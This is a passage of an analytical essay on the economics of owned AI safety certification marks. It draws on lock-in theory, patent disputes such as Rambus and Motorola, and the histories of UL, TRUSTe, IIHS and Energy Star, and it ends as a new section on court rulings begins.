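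Suppose two AI safety standards compete, and a certificate under either costs $10,000 to issue. Several certifiers use the open standard and charge exactly that. The other standard has an owner, and developers value its certificates at $5,000 less. To win the first 50 developers, the owner has to charge just under $5,000 each, so it loses about $250,000. But buyers then come to recognise its mark, which makes a certificate worth $12,000 more to each of the next 500 developers. The owner can charge them nearly $17,000 each and make about $3.5 million. No certifier using the open standard would match the early discount, because its competitors would serve the later customers at cost and it couldn't recover the loss.

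Katz and Shapiro found that an owned standard can beat a better one that nobody owns. In their model, ownership can also help a good standard through an expensive start. If both standards have owners, the advantage goes to the one that will be better in the future, because its owner expects larger profits and can afford deeper discounts now.

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this literature, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) call the contest for early users competition "for the market". In the simplest models, it works as well as ordinary competition because owners pass their future profits to users as early discounts. With network effects, however, early users get the discount and later users pay for it. In the example, 50 developers each saved $5,000, and 500 later ones each paid $7,000 above cost. A low fee in a mark's first years is therefore poor evidence of what its owner will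 charge once buyers insist on the mark.

### What a locked-in user will tolerate

There is a limit to what an owner can charge. Suppose that a developer would have to spend a one-off amount *S* to move to an equally good standard, and that its present standard costs it *m* more each year than the alternative would. With the discount factor *δ* from the previous section, staying forever costs an extra

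*m + δm + δ²m + … = m/(1 − δ)*.

The developer stays as long as this is no more than *S*, so the largest premium it will tolerate is

*m = (1 − δ)S*.

If switching costs $300,000 and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9, the owner can overcharge the customer by $30,000 a year without losing them. *Switching Costs* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) derives the same markup for internet providers, with an interest rate in place of *δ*.

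Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in the published version of their survey, allow for customers who may leave the market. If *φ* is the chance that a customer will still be in the market next year, the limit on the premium rises to *(1 − φδ)S*. A startup with an 80% chance of surviving each year would tolerate a premium of $84,000 because it may not last long enough to recover the cost of switching, so young AI companies could be the easiest customers to overcharge.

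In theory, competition should return this money in advance. In Shapiro and Varian's model, suppliers compete so hard for new customers that the first-year discount equals the whole switching cost. With the numbers above, a developer would get its first year at $270,000 below cost and then pay $30,000 above cost every year, and the two would cancel out overall. Such a large discount seems unlikely for a certificate. If a certificate costs $30,000 to issue, giving it away is a price only $30,000 below cost, and to go lower the owner would have to pay developers to be certified. Farrell and Klemperer also warn that very low introductory prices may attract customers who never buy again. The owner would probably keep most of the later premium.

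The owner can also exploit its advantage by letting quality slip, and Farrell and Klemperer note that future quality can be hard to specify in a contract. For a safety standard, lower quality could mean weaker tests or slower revision. The developer in the example would accept a fee $30,000 too high, tests worth $30,000 a year less to it, or some of each.

Suppose a standard loses $10,000 of its annual value to a developer for each year since its last edition, while a rival charges the same fee and keeps its standard current. With the same switching cost and discount factor, the developer would tolerate a gap of up to six years between editions. If the gap were seven years, it would switch to the rival before the next edition came out.

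An owner that can set its fee freely will often raise the fee rather than lower quality, because a higher fee brings in the full $30,000, while skipping work saves only what the work would have cost. Lowering quality becomes more attractive if a contract or regulator caps the fee, or if customers would notice a higher fee but not a weaker test. The limit also includes only the developer's own losses, not the public's.

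### The dispute over the keyboard

These formulas show how bad a standard can get before users leave, but not how often users are stuck with a bad one. Economists have debated that question mainly using the example of the typewriter keyboard.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how an inventor rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not much more than 5,000 such machines in the United States, and better mechanisms soon removed the original reason for the layout. Within about 15 years, the industry was settling on it anyway. David attributes this to three causes. Typists' skills had to match their machines, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase (and each new machine made QWERTY more worth learning), and retraining a typist on another layout was expensive.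 Makers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adapted to the typists. He concludes that competition had led the industry to settle too early on "the wrong system".

His evidence that it was wrong came largely from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with the rival Dvorak layout. Retraining a group of typists supposedly paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their article for general readers, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), undermines a Navy study that favoured the Dvorak layout. In that study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, while 18 given further training on QWERTY improved by only 28%. But the Navy compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for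 the QWERTY group. Averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. A professor who later tested keyboards for the government reported that August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak layout, had run the Navy experiment himself.

Earle Strong, a professor, retrained ten government typists on Dvorak in the 1950s. They needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY.

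Liebowitz and Margolis clearly have the stronger argument about the Navy study. Strong's test is less decisive than they suggest, because it was small and used people who already knew QWERTY. It is good evidence that trained typists should not switch, but it doesn't show which layout a beginner should learn. Farrell and Klemperer estimate the strength of the network effect from beginners' choices. If typists spend a fifth of their working time typing and QWERTY slows them by 5%, they lose 1% of their output. Beginners who choose QWERTY anyway must think that being able to use everyone else's keyboard is worth at least that much. If QWERTY is no slower, the network effect isn't needed to explain their choice.

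David later wrote that judging the economic harm from this kind of history involves difficult questions about what would have happened otherwise. The keyboard is also an awkward guide to owned safety standards because nobody controlled QWERTY or collected a fee from everyone who used it, so it is an example of lock-in without an owner. A poor safety standard could also survive longer than a poor keyboard, because an AI developer cannot easily find out how many accidents it would have had under a different standard, whereas a typist can try another keyboard and time the result.

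Liebowitz and Margolis argue more generally that lock-in models leave out entrepreneurs, who can profit by helping users switch, for example by offering training. This argument does apply to AI safety standards. The owner of a rival safety mark would pay for a developer's new tests if it expected to earn the money back, which is more likely if the dominant mark has become much worse than its own.

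### Rambus and the memory chip standards

Owning one patent used in a standard can be nearly as valuable as owning the standard. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Electronic Communications & IT* (2010), most standards bodies therefore require members to disclose relevant patents before the body adopts a standard, and to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms (FRAND, or RAND in many American cases). The case of Rambus, which designs and licenses memory technology, shows what can happen when a standards committee gets neither disclosure nor a licensing promise.

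The committee belonged to JEDEC, an industry body that sets standards for computer memory. The D.C. Circuit's *Rambus Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2008) gives the chronology. Rambus's founders applied for their first patent in April 1990, and the company joined JEDEC in February 1992. JEDEC approved SDRAM, a standard for faster memory, in 1993 and began work on its successor, DDR. Rambus attended its last JEDEC meeting in December 1995 and formally withdrew in June 1996. It waited until 1999, when JEDEC had also approved DDR, to tell major manufacturers that its patents covered two technologies in SDRAM and four in DDR. About 90% of memory production followed these standards.

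The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, brought a complaint against Rambus in 2002. An administrative judge dismissed it, but in July 2006 the commissioners ruled that Rambus had deceived the committee and unlawfully gained a monopoly. In February 2007 they limited its royalties to 0.25% on SDRAM and 0.5% on DDR for three years, and to zero after that.

In April 2008 the appeals court set both orders aside. The FTC had found that if Rambus had been honest, JEDEC would either have chosen other technologies or have kept Rambus's and demanded a RAND promise, but it could not tell which. The court assumed that keeping out rival technologies would have harmed competition. But if JEDEC would have chosen Rambus's technologies anyway, the deception had only let a lawful monopolist charge more, which American monopoly law does not forbid. The judges also doubted that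 Rambus had broken JEDEC's disclosure rules, because the written policy covered patents and pending applications but did not mention plans to amend them.

The court added that high prices tend to attract competitors, so a RAND promise would have meant less competition from other technologies. *Rambus Ruling Overturned*, a commentary on a website about standards, calls this reasoning a startling misunderstanding. The criticism seems right for a market that has already settled on a standard. A chip maker whose customers need JEDEC memory cannot use a cheaper technology that the standard excludes, however high the royalty gets.

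The European Commission took a different approach, announcing on 9 December 2009 that it had made Rambus's offer to cap its royalties legally binding (*Antitrust*, 2009). The cap was 1.5% for DDR2 and later types of memory, with separate rates for the chips that control memory, according to Softpedia's *Investigation begun in 2007 concerning violations of E.U. competition laws finally closes*. Chip makers would pay nothing for the two older standards, which JEDEC had worked on while Rambus was a member. Rambus (2009) stressed that the settlement included no fine and no finding of liability.

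A 1.5% royalty on a $10 memory chip is 15 cents, which computer buyers would hardly have noticed. The delay is more worrying, because ten years passed between Rambus's first demands and the European caps, and by then the industry had moved on from the disputed standards. The case also shows that a committee does not automatically protect users from a private owner. JEDEC controlled the text, but its vague disclosure rules allowed one member to collect royalties from nearly everyone. An AI safety committee that adopted a patented test method could run into the same problem.

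### What a "reasonable" royalty turned out to be

Motorola's promise to license its patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms did not prevent a long fight with Microsoft. The patents covered parts of the Wi-Fi and H.264 video compression standards. In October 2010 Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of each finished product, such as an Xbox console or a computer running Windows, for the patents on each standard. On a $200 console, that is $4.50 per standard. Microsoft sued the following month, arguing that the demand broke Motorola's promise.

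Neither standards body had set a royalty rate, so James Robart, a federal judge in Seattle, had to work one out. He estimated what the two companies would have agreed to in good faith, given Motorola's promise. The royalty was to reflect what the patented technology added to the product, not the extra value it gained because everybody had to use the standard. In April 2013 he set the Wi-Fi royalty at 3.471 cents per Xbox and the video royalty at 0.555 cents per unit. On a $200 console, Motorola had asked for about 130 times his Wi-Fi rate and about 800 times his video rate. The top of the range he considered reasonable for Wi-Fi was 19.5 cents.

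A jury later awarded Microsoft about $14.5 million in damages, and an appeals court upheld the result in July 2015. Motorola maintained that its letters were only opening offers, which do overstate what an owner expects to get. Still, the gap between those offers and the court's rate shows how little a commitment to "reasonable" fees restrains an owner until a judge sets the rate. Microsoft could afford almost five years of litigation, but a small AI company disputing certification fees would probably just pay them.

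Another weakness of FRAND as a model for safety marks is that it governs what an owner charges for patents, not the quality of the technology. Neither Rambus's customers nor Microsoft complained that the technology had got worse. A similar promise from the owner of a safety mark could hold down the fee but leave the owner free to spend less on tests and revisions. The non-discrimination part would be more useful, at least where the owner also sells AI products, because it would stop the owner from charging competitors more for the same certificate.

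### When users can still refuse

Rambus and Motorola made their demands after manufacturers had committed themselves, but Apple asked for money too early, before manufacturers had committed to FireWire. Apple had led the development of this connection for video cameras and disk drives, which could carry 400 megabits a second when the rival USB could carry 12. In early 1999 Apple asked manufacturers for $1 per port. A company making ten million computers a year with two ports each would have owed $20 million a year, while Intel and its partners charged no royalty for USB. Apple and other patent holders soon agreed on 25 cents per device instead, which would have cut that bill to $2.5 million.

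Cutting the fee didn't save FireWire. It remained common on video cameras and Apple's computers, but USB became the usual connection on other computers. A new version of USB in 2000 removed most of FireWire's speed advantage, and Apple eventually dropped FireWire too. The fee was only one cause of its decline, because FireWire also needed more expensive chips. But the case fits the formula above, because manufacturers that had not yet adopted FireWire had no switching cost and so would tolerate no premium.

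That kind of failure would reduce a safety mark's coverage, so an owner that wants its mark to spread has good reason to keep the fee low while companies can still refuse the mark.

Apple introduced its Lightning connector in 2012 and charged accessory makers for a licence, while other phone makers gradually moved to USB-C. The European Commission had first tried a voluntary agreement, in 2009. Under it, the industry went from about 30 kinds of phone charger to three, but Apple could comply by offering an adapter. In 2022 the EU passed a law requiring USB-C on phones, tablets and similar devices sold from 28 December 2024, and on laptops from 28 April 2026. Apple argued that the rule would hold back innovation, but it switched to USB-C with the iPhone 15 in September 2023, more than a year before the deadline.

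Legislators could require USB-C fairly easily because it was a good alternative that most of the industry already used. They also created a new form of lock-in, since no phone maker can now replace USB-C with something better on its own. To limit that risk, the law lets the Commission update the technical requirements without new legislation, and the Commission did so in 2023. A government that wanted to dislodge a company-owned AI safety mark would need a credible replacement and a quick way to revise it.

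### How far this applies to safety marks

An AI system can carry two safety certificates, as a dryer can carry two labels, whereas a phone with one socket has to commit to one connector. Farrell and Klemperer describe the same thing in payment cards, where shops accept several cards and customers carry several, which weakens the network effect. A developer that dislikes the dominant mark can add a second one and drop the first when enough buyers recognise the new one. If the second certificate costs $60,000 and that cost is the only barrier to switching, the developer will switch if the owner of the first overcharges it by more than $6,000 a year.

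For technical reasons, lock-in should be much weaker for safety marks than for memory chips. Any lock-in that does arise will mostly be because someone has named one mark in a document.

Customer contracts are the most likely source of lock-in. Suppose the developer has 40 contracts that require the dominant mark by name, and renegotiating each would cost $5,000 in legal work and delay, adding $200,000. If its insurer also gives better terms only to holders of that mark, and a new policy would cost $40,000 more to arrange, the total, including the tests, comes to $300,000. The tolerable excess is then back at $30,000 a year, five times what the tests alone would allow. Adding "or an equivalent certification" to those contracts would remove much of the difference, provided someone other than the mark's owner decided what was equivalent.

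When the owner of the mark also sells the insurance policy, as AIUC does, it could use premiums to make leaving more expensive. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish real switching costs, such as learning a new system, from contractual ones that a seller creates, such as airline loyalty schemes. A premium discount that grew with each year of continuous certification would work like a loyalty scheme, since a client that left would lose it. The discount could also reflect a real fall in risk, because an insurer learns about a client over time. An outsider could not easily tell how much of the discount reflected lower risk and how much served to retain the client.

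A statute can create stronger lock-in than a contract because the parties cannot negotiate their way out of it. If a law accepts only one company's mark, as Nevada's does with the card industry's standard, a developer cannot make another mark acceptable by spending more. The formula then no longer limits the fee, and the owner can charge up to what access to the market is worth. American workplace rules once favoured UL in a similar way, until OSHA opened the market to other laboratories. A law that accepts any recognised framework, as the Texas defence does, creates much less lock-in but makes it easier for developers to choose an easy standard.

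Test sets are harder to deal with. If an owner keeps its test questions and attack prompts secret, no other certifier can reproduce its results. Buyers who have compared systems by those results for years would find a rival's scores hard to interpret, and developers would have tuned their systems to tests the rival does not use. Publishing everything would let competitors in, but developers could then train their systems on the questions, so a pass would mean less. This is less of a problem for hair dryers, because their makers gain little from knowing exactly how the laboratory will put a dryer in water. For AI, secrecy protects both the reliability of the mark and the owner's position. One compromise would be for the owner to license the hidden tests to competing certifiers under strict confidentiality, on terms it did not set alone.

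## Histories of four safety marks

The disputes over chips and cables were mostly about money. The owner of a safety mark can do another kind of damage by letting its tests become less rigorous, and the best way to find out whether owners do this is to look at marks with a long history.

Four marks have unusually full public records. A publicly traded company owns the UL mark on electrical goods. TRUSTe, which issued a seal for website privacy, began as a nonprofit and became a for-profit company. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that publishes crash ratings, and the US government owns Energy Star. Privacy and energy use are not safety in the ordinary sense, but buyers cannot easily check claims about them either.

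### UL

Fire insurers first funded UL. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, came to Chicago in 1893 to work for the local fire insurers, who sent him to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. The next year he opened a laboratory in a fire patrol station with $350 worth of equipment. The insurers had to pay when buildings burned, so they wanted tests that found faults. UL published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. Fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested gradually replaced the insurers' money, decades before UL had outside shareholders.

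The mark also became very hard to avoid. Insurers and local electrical inspectors looked for it, and in the 1970s the federal government began to do so too. OSHA, then new, accepted workplace electrical equipment if a "Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory" had certified it. In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) recounts that the rule named UL and Factory Mutual, an insurers' laboratory, as examples but gave other laboratories no way to prove they qualified.

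Companies have a reason to cheat to get a label that nearly every buyer expects. Federal Pacific Electric made circuit breakers, which are supposed to cut the current when a circuit carries more than its wires can safely take. A New Jersey court found that the company had cheated in its tests to get UL's approval, according to the notice to breaker owners reproduced in InspectAPedia's *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement notice*. The notice covered breakers sold from 1971 to 1980. Reliance Electric, which bought Federal Pacific in 1979, had said much the same in a 1982 filing, admitting to "deceptive and improper practices", according to Legal Reader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018).

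Nothing in these accounts suggests that UL took part in the fraud. It was a nonprofit with very little competition at the time, which is close to the arrangement that works best in Strausz's model. But Strausz assumes that the certifier measures quality perfectly, and an applicant could fool UL.

It is still unclear how much harm the fraud did. Reliance reported the problem to the Consumer Product Safety Commission in June 1980, and the agency's own tests confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's requirements for cutting the current in time. Reliance replied that they might fail only at overloads too small to overheat household wiring. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (1983) closed the case without deciding whether Reliance was right, because finding out would have cost several million dollars and its annual budget was $34 million. A federal agency could not afford to measure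 the danger of a mass-produced breaker even after its maker's owner had reported the fault, so outsiders will often struggle to detect a false certificate for an AI system.

#### Competition from other laboratories

MET Laboratories, a small firm in Baltimore, first applied for OSHA recognition in May 1974. OSHA had published a procedure for such applications in 1973 but never put it into effect. The FTC complained twice. MET sued in 1982, and OSHA settled the case by agreeing to issue new rules before the end of March 1984, but it missed the deadline. In an analysis that year, OSHA conceded that it had created "an OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly". MET sued again in 1987, and an exasperated judge gave the agency 120 days.

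OSHA's final rule (Federal Register, 1988) removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions and set out how any independent laboratory could qualify. MET received recognition on 16 May 1989 (according to a later notice on GovInfo), 15 years after it first applied.

UL kept some of its privileges even then. OSHA gave it and Factory Mutual temporary recognition for five years without the reviews that other laboratories had to pass. When OSHA extended that recognition, MET sued a third time. Meanwhile, UL had begun to let some customers run their own tests and draft reports for its approval. An OSHA auditor wrote in an internal memo that these programs appeared to go beyond the agency's rules. But UL issued at least 80% of the certifications for electrical appliances, so OSHA could hardly shut it out. In March 1995 the agency reinterpreted its rules to let laboratories accept manufacturers'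 test data if the laboratories made the final decision, and in June it recognised UL. An article in *In Compliance Magazine* that openly sides with MET found no proof that UL's programs had endangered anybody. Still, the episode illustrates how a certifier can become too important for a regulator to punish, and so stand to lose a smaller share of its profit in a scandal.

Competition brought manufacturers lower prices and shorter waits, but its effect on safety is much less clear. In 1988 OSHA saw no evidence that the change would reduce workers' safety, but that was a forecast, and no study seems to have compared accidents before and after. The fall in hair-dryer deaths after 1988 probably had other causes. The new laboratories competed mainly over testing, often to standards that UL had written, so this history offers little evidence about competition between standards.

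#### The move to profit

In 2012 UL's nonprofit parent transferred testing and certification to a for-profit subsidiary. In 2021, according to UL Solutions, the parent handed the writing of standards to a separate nonprofit. The three organisations took their present names in 2022: UL Research Institutes (the parent), UL Standards & Engagement (the nonprofit that publishes the standards) and UL Solutions (the company that certifies products and owns the mark).

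According to a September 2024 prospectus (UL Solutions, 2024), the nonprofit UL Standards & Engagement sold 38.87 million of the company's shares at $28 each in the April offering, for about $1.09 billion, and was selling another 20 million at $49. The company received nothing from either sale.

The nonprofit kept control because each of its remaining shares carries ten votes and everybody else's carries one. If it holds a fraction *x* of all shares, its fraction of the votes is

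*10x/(1 + 9x)*.

After a further sale in 2025 it had 94.3% of the votes, according to UL Solutions. That implies it owned about 62% of the shares. It could sell shares until it owned just over 9% of them and still outvote all the other shareholders combined, unless an event turned its shares into ordinary ones.

The nonprofit that controls UL Solutions could stop it from cutting corners for profit. But the nonprofit also owns most of the company, which sells testing against the standards the nonprofit publishes. It therefore gains from requirements that need a lot of testing, and these are not always the ones that prevent the most harm. UL Solutions also drafts outlines of requirements for new products itself, such as UL 3115 for AI, and standards committees often adopt them later.

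The prospectus also reports that about 99% of the company's 500 largest customers in each recent year were still buying from it in 2023. These customers may be satisfied, but a certifier that rarely loses large customers has little reason to worry about disappointing them.

There seems to be no good evidence on whether UL's testing became stricter or laxer after 2012. To find out, somebody would have to buy certified products from shops over many years, retest them, and compare the failure rates of UL-certified products with those of products certified by others. Recall figures are a poor substitute because they also depend on how hard regulators look.

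### TRUSTe

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and CommerceNet, an industry consortium, founded TRUSTe as a nonprofit in 1997. Websites that met its requirements could display its seal for a yearly fee based on their revenue. By 2008 the fee ranged from $500 to $25,000, according to *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (Connolly, 2008). Some clients also gave money as sponsors. TRUSTe's fact sheet (2007) lists AOL and Microsoft, which had both held its seal, among its sponsors.

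TRUSTe's standard was weak from the start. It first planned to offer three icons, for good, acceptable and bad privacy policies, but no site wanted to display the bad one. TRUSTe settled on a single badge, which at first meant little more than that a site had a privacy policy. This closely matches Lizzeri's prediction that a certifier will reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. Later, TRUSTe's chief executive, Fran Maier, said that it would not attract companies if it required them to get every user's consent for any use of personal data. The monopolist in Spence's model reasons the same way about its marginal customer.

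#### What the seal told visitors

Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The figures come from an earlier version, Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, which covered about half a million popular sites:

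| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal should make visitors more confident only if good sites are more likely to carry it than bad ones. Edelman found TRUSTe's seal on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew only these figures should have trusted a site slightly less if it displayed the seal. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail a test.

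The measure of trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised. Its software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed the site's downloads to look for spyware. TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict junk mail or spyware. A site could send its users large amounts of email and still comply, so the result reflects low stringency as well as low fidelity.

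TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be consistent with Edelman's finding, because dubious sites have the most to gain from a seal. Certification could improve every site that applied and still leave certified sites worse than average. Edelman measured how well the seal indicated that a site was trustworthy and did not measure how much harm it prevented.

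BBBOnLine, a rival owned by a business association, evaluated applicants in more detail than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. BBBOnLine's members did better, although with only three bad sites among 287, the difference could be chance. Websites paid for both seals, so that arrangement alone cannot explain TRUSTe's results. But BBBOnLine certified only about 700 sites at its peak, had a backlog of applications, and closed in July 2008, when TRUSTe had about 2,400 members.

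#### Before and after the conversion

TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in July 2008. Edelman's membership lists end in January 2006, so shareholders cannot have caused what he found. Judging by how the sites behaved later, 1.8% of the January 2000 members and 3.4% of the January 2006 members were untrustworthy. The seal seems to have been getting worse under its nonprofit owner.

TRUSTe was also lenient with large clients while it was a nonprofit. In 2006 AOL published three months of searches by 650,000 users, many of whom outsiders could identify. TRUSTe took no action against AOL, which sponsored it, and the next year named AOL one of the three most trusted companies for privacy. Connolly found only one major company that TRUSTe had ever expelled, and New York's attorney general was already investigating that company.

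TRUSTe had a reasonable case for converting to a for-profit company. Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy?* (2011) reports that it checked sites by hand and could not afford to build automated systems, while better-funded rivals were entering the market. Maier threatened to resign unless the board agreed, and most clients told her they did not care about nonprofit status. The new company raised $10 million from investors. One of them, Accel, also owned part of Facebook, which held TRUSTe's seal, so Connolly saw a possible conflict of interest. A nonprofit could not have had that conflict, but taking sponsorship from AOL was not obviously better.

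In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. Its complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified client each year but had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe was a nonprofit for about the first two and a half of those seven years, then became a for-profit company. It missed reviews both before and after the change, but the complaint does not count them by year, so there is no way to tell whether the change made the lapses more frequent.

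TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. Its chief executive said that the missed reviews involved clients with multiyear contracts, most of whom it had checked every other year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The final order, announced by the FTC (2015), required TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and report in more detail on its certification of children's sites. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, probably less than many of the reviews would have cost. Detection took years and the penalty was small, so TRUSTe had little to lose in the terms of the condition for honesty.

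New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan most or all of the children's pages on 32 customers' sites for tracking software, and the company settled in April 2017, according to the law firm Hunton (2017).

The FTC's case also depended on TRUSTe's claim that it rechecked clients every year, which made skipping the reviews deceptive. If TRUSTe had promised less, or demanded even less of websites, the FTC would have had a much weaker case. The law against deception can punish a private owner for failing to apply its standard as promised, but it does not stop the owner from openly setting a low standard.

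### The IIHS crash ratings

Insurance associations set up the IIHS in 1959, and car insurers still fund it. It crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It usually buys the cars from dealers, so a maker cannot send in a specially prepared one. For some ratings, it accepts data from makers' own tests and audits a sample. The IIHS can rate a car without the maker's request, and makers cannot suppress a bad rating, so they cannot shop for a better one.

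By 2012, nearly every new car earned the top rating in the IIHS's older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. But people were still dying in frontal crashes. The institute's researchers studied serious frontal crashes of cars with good ratings and found that about a quarter involved only the outer edge of the front. The impact in such a crash can miss the car's main energy-absorbing beams and push the front wheel back towards the driver's feet. So the institute added a test in which only 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at the same speed.

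Many cars did badly. The first three groups that the institute tested gave these results:

| Group | Cars tested | Good or acceptable | Marginal or poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midsize luxury cars (August 2012) | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Other midsize cars (December 2012) | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Small SUVs (May 2013) | 13 | 2 | 11 |

The IIHS lost no income by announcing that 24 of 42 models fell short, including several from Mercedes, Audi and Lexus. A certifier that depended on carmakers' fees would have found it very hard to make that announcement.

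Carmakers responded by strengthening the frame around the driver and adding structures at the front corners to absorb energy or help the car slide past the barrier. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. The institute's own researchers later estimated that drivers of cars rated good in this test were about 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, a useful but modest improvement.

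Some makers had improved only the side that the IIHS tested. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed as well as it had on the driver's side. The structure of a Toyota RAV4 was pushed in 13 inches further on the passenger side than on the driver's side. The IIHS began rating the passenger side the next year. AI developers could similarly train a system to pass the published tests, so the standard's owner would need to keep running tests that developers did not expect.

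Insurers have a reason to fund this work because they pay many of the costs of crashes. An insurer would gain little from funding it alone, since its competitors would enjoy the same savings, but all of them benefit when they share the cost. Their interests still differ from the public's, because insurers care about the cost of claims, and the death of somebody with little insurance cover may cost them less than a long-lasting injury.

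### Energy Star

The US government started Energy Star in 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Energy Department ran it together. It had no shareholders and did not depend on certification fees. It also did hardly any checking. Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* explains that companies got the label by saying their products qualified.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested Energy Star by inventing four companies and submitting 20 products between June 2009 and March 2010, according to Government Executive's *Energy Star program comes under attack* (2010). The program approved 15 and rejected two. The other three got no response, The Honolulu Advertiser reported. The investigators started with ordinary products and made them stranger when nobody objected. The approved products included an alarm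 clock that ran on petrol and an "air cleaner" that was really a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The approvals mattered financially because about $300 million of federal money was going into rebates for efficient products, including those with the label.

The GAO's test showed that a dishonest company could easily get the label, but not that most labels were false. Most real manufacturers have reputations to protect and competitors, and a competitor with a laboratory can expose a false claim about a refrigerator. But the program's own controls would not have stopped a manufacturer from lying.

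The EPA quickly reformed the process. From 2011 it required makers to have products tested in a laboratory it recognised, and a certifier had to review the results before a maker could use the label. Certifiers also had to retest some products each year. Makers paid for all of this, and some told the GAO in 2011 that they were considering taking part less because of the cost. If many had left, the label would have lost coverage as it gained fidelity. But 96% of American dishwashers later carried the label, so this does not seem to have happened, at least for dishwashers.

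The GAO exposed a weakness at little expense, using some paperwork and a feather duster, and the government took about a year to correct it. Somebody could test an AI certifier the same way, by submitting a system with a known flaw and seeing whether it passed.

### Comparing the four

Four cases cannot show how often private owners let standards decline, especially when the cases are known partly because something went dramatically wrong. Much less would be written about a mark that worked without trouble for 50 years. The most useful comparisons are between the same mark at two times, or between two marks that are alike in most other ways.

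| Mark | Owner | Who pays for the checks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL | Nonprofit, then a company under a nonprofit's control | Makers | Laboratory tests and factory inspections, with some makers' data |
| TRUSTe | Nonprofit, then a company | Websites | Largely websites' own statements in its nonprofit years |
| IIHS ratings | Nonprofit | Car insurers | Mostly crash tests of cars bought from dealers |
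| Energy Star to 2010 | Government | Nobody, as makers vouched for themselves | Makers' own reports |
| Energy Star from 2011 | Government | Makers | Tests by recognised laboratories |

There is evidence that TRUSTe's checks were lax both before and after it changed its type of owner, while its source of income stayed the same. Energy Star became much harder to fool after it changed its checks under the same owner. The IIHS and the early TRUSTe were both private nonprofits, but the IIHS kept raising its standard while TRUSTe let its seal decline. These histories suggest that the type of owner matters less than whether someone independent of the applicant gathers the evidence.

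The effect of who pays is less straightforward. Energy Star became more reliable when makers began to pay for outside tests, because previously there had been none. A check that the client pays for can be much better than taking the client's word. Who pays probably affects a standard's strictness more than its reliability. TRUSTe expected to lose customers if it asked for more, whereas the IIHS had no such customers. UL has more mixed incentives, because a tougher requirement can bring in fees for new tests but can also drive makers to another laboratory.

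The IIHS and TRUSTe also differ in their exposure to losses. The insurers that fund the IIHS pay when cars protect people poorly. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, and a privacy breach at a certified site cost it nothing directly. Courts can increase a certifier's exposure by holding it liable for careless work, but they had not done so for TRUSTe.

Ownership seems to affect how outsiders can force a change. A senator could ask the GAO to investigate Energy Star, and the agencies that ran it had to answer to Congress. Nobody had the same authority over TRUSTe. Edelman was circulating his results by 2006, but the FTC did not bring its case until 2014. Government can also get in the way of change, though. OSHA protected UL's position for years, and MET needed three lawsuits to change that.

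None of the four closely matches AIUC. Its fees give it a reason to be lenient, as TRUSTe's did, but its insurance policies give it some of the same reason to be strict that the IIHS's insurers have. A certifier's link to insurers' losses can weaken over time, as UL's did when manufacturers started paying for its work.

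## Court rulings on safety standards and their owners

Outsiders can also force a change through lawsuits. Lawsuits bring out internal letters and sworn testimony that no owner would have published, so the rulings describe the misuse of standards in unusual detail. The rulings are a biased sample, though, because people rarely sue over a standard that works.

### Shutting out competitors

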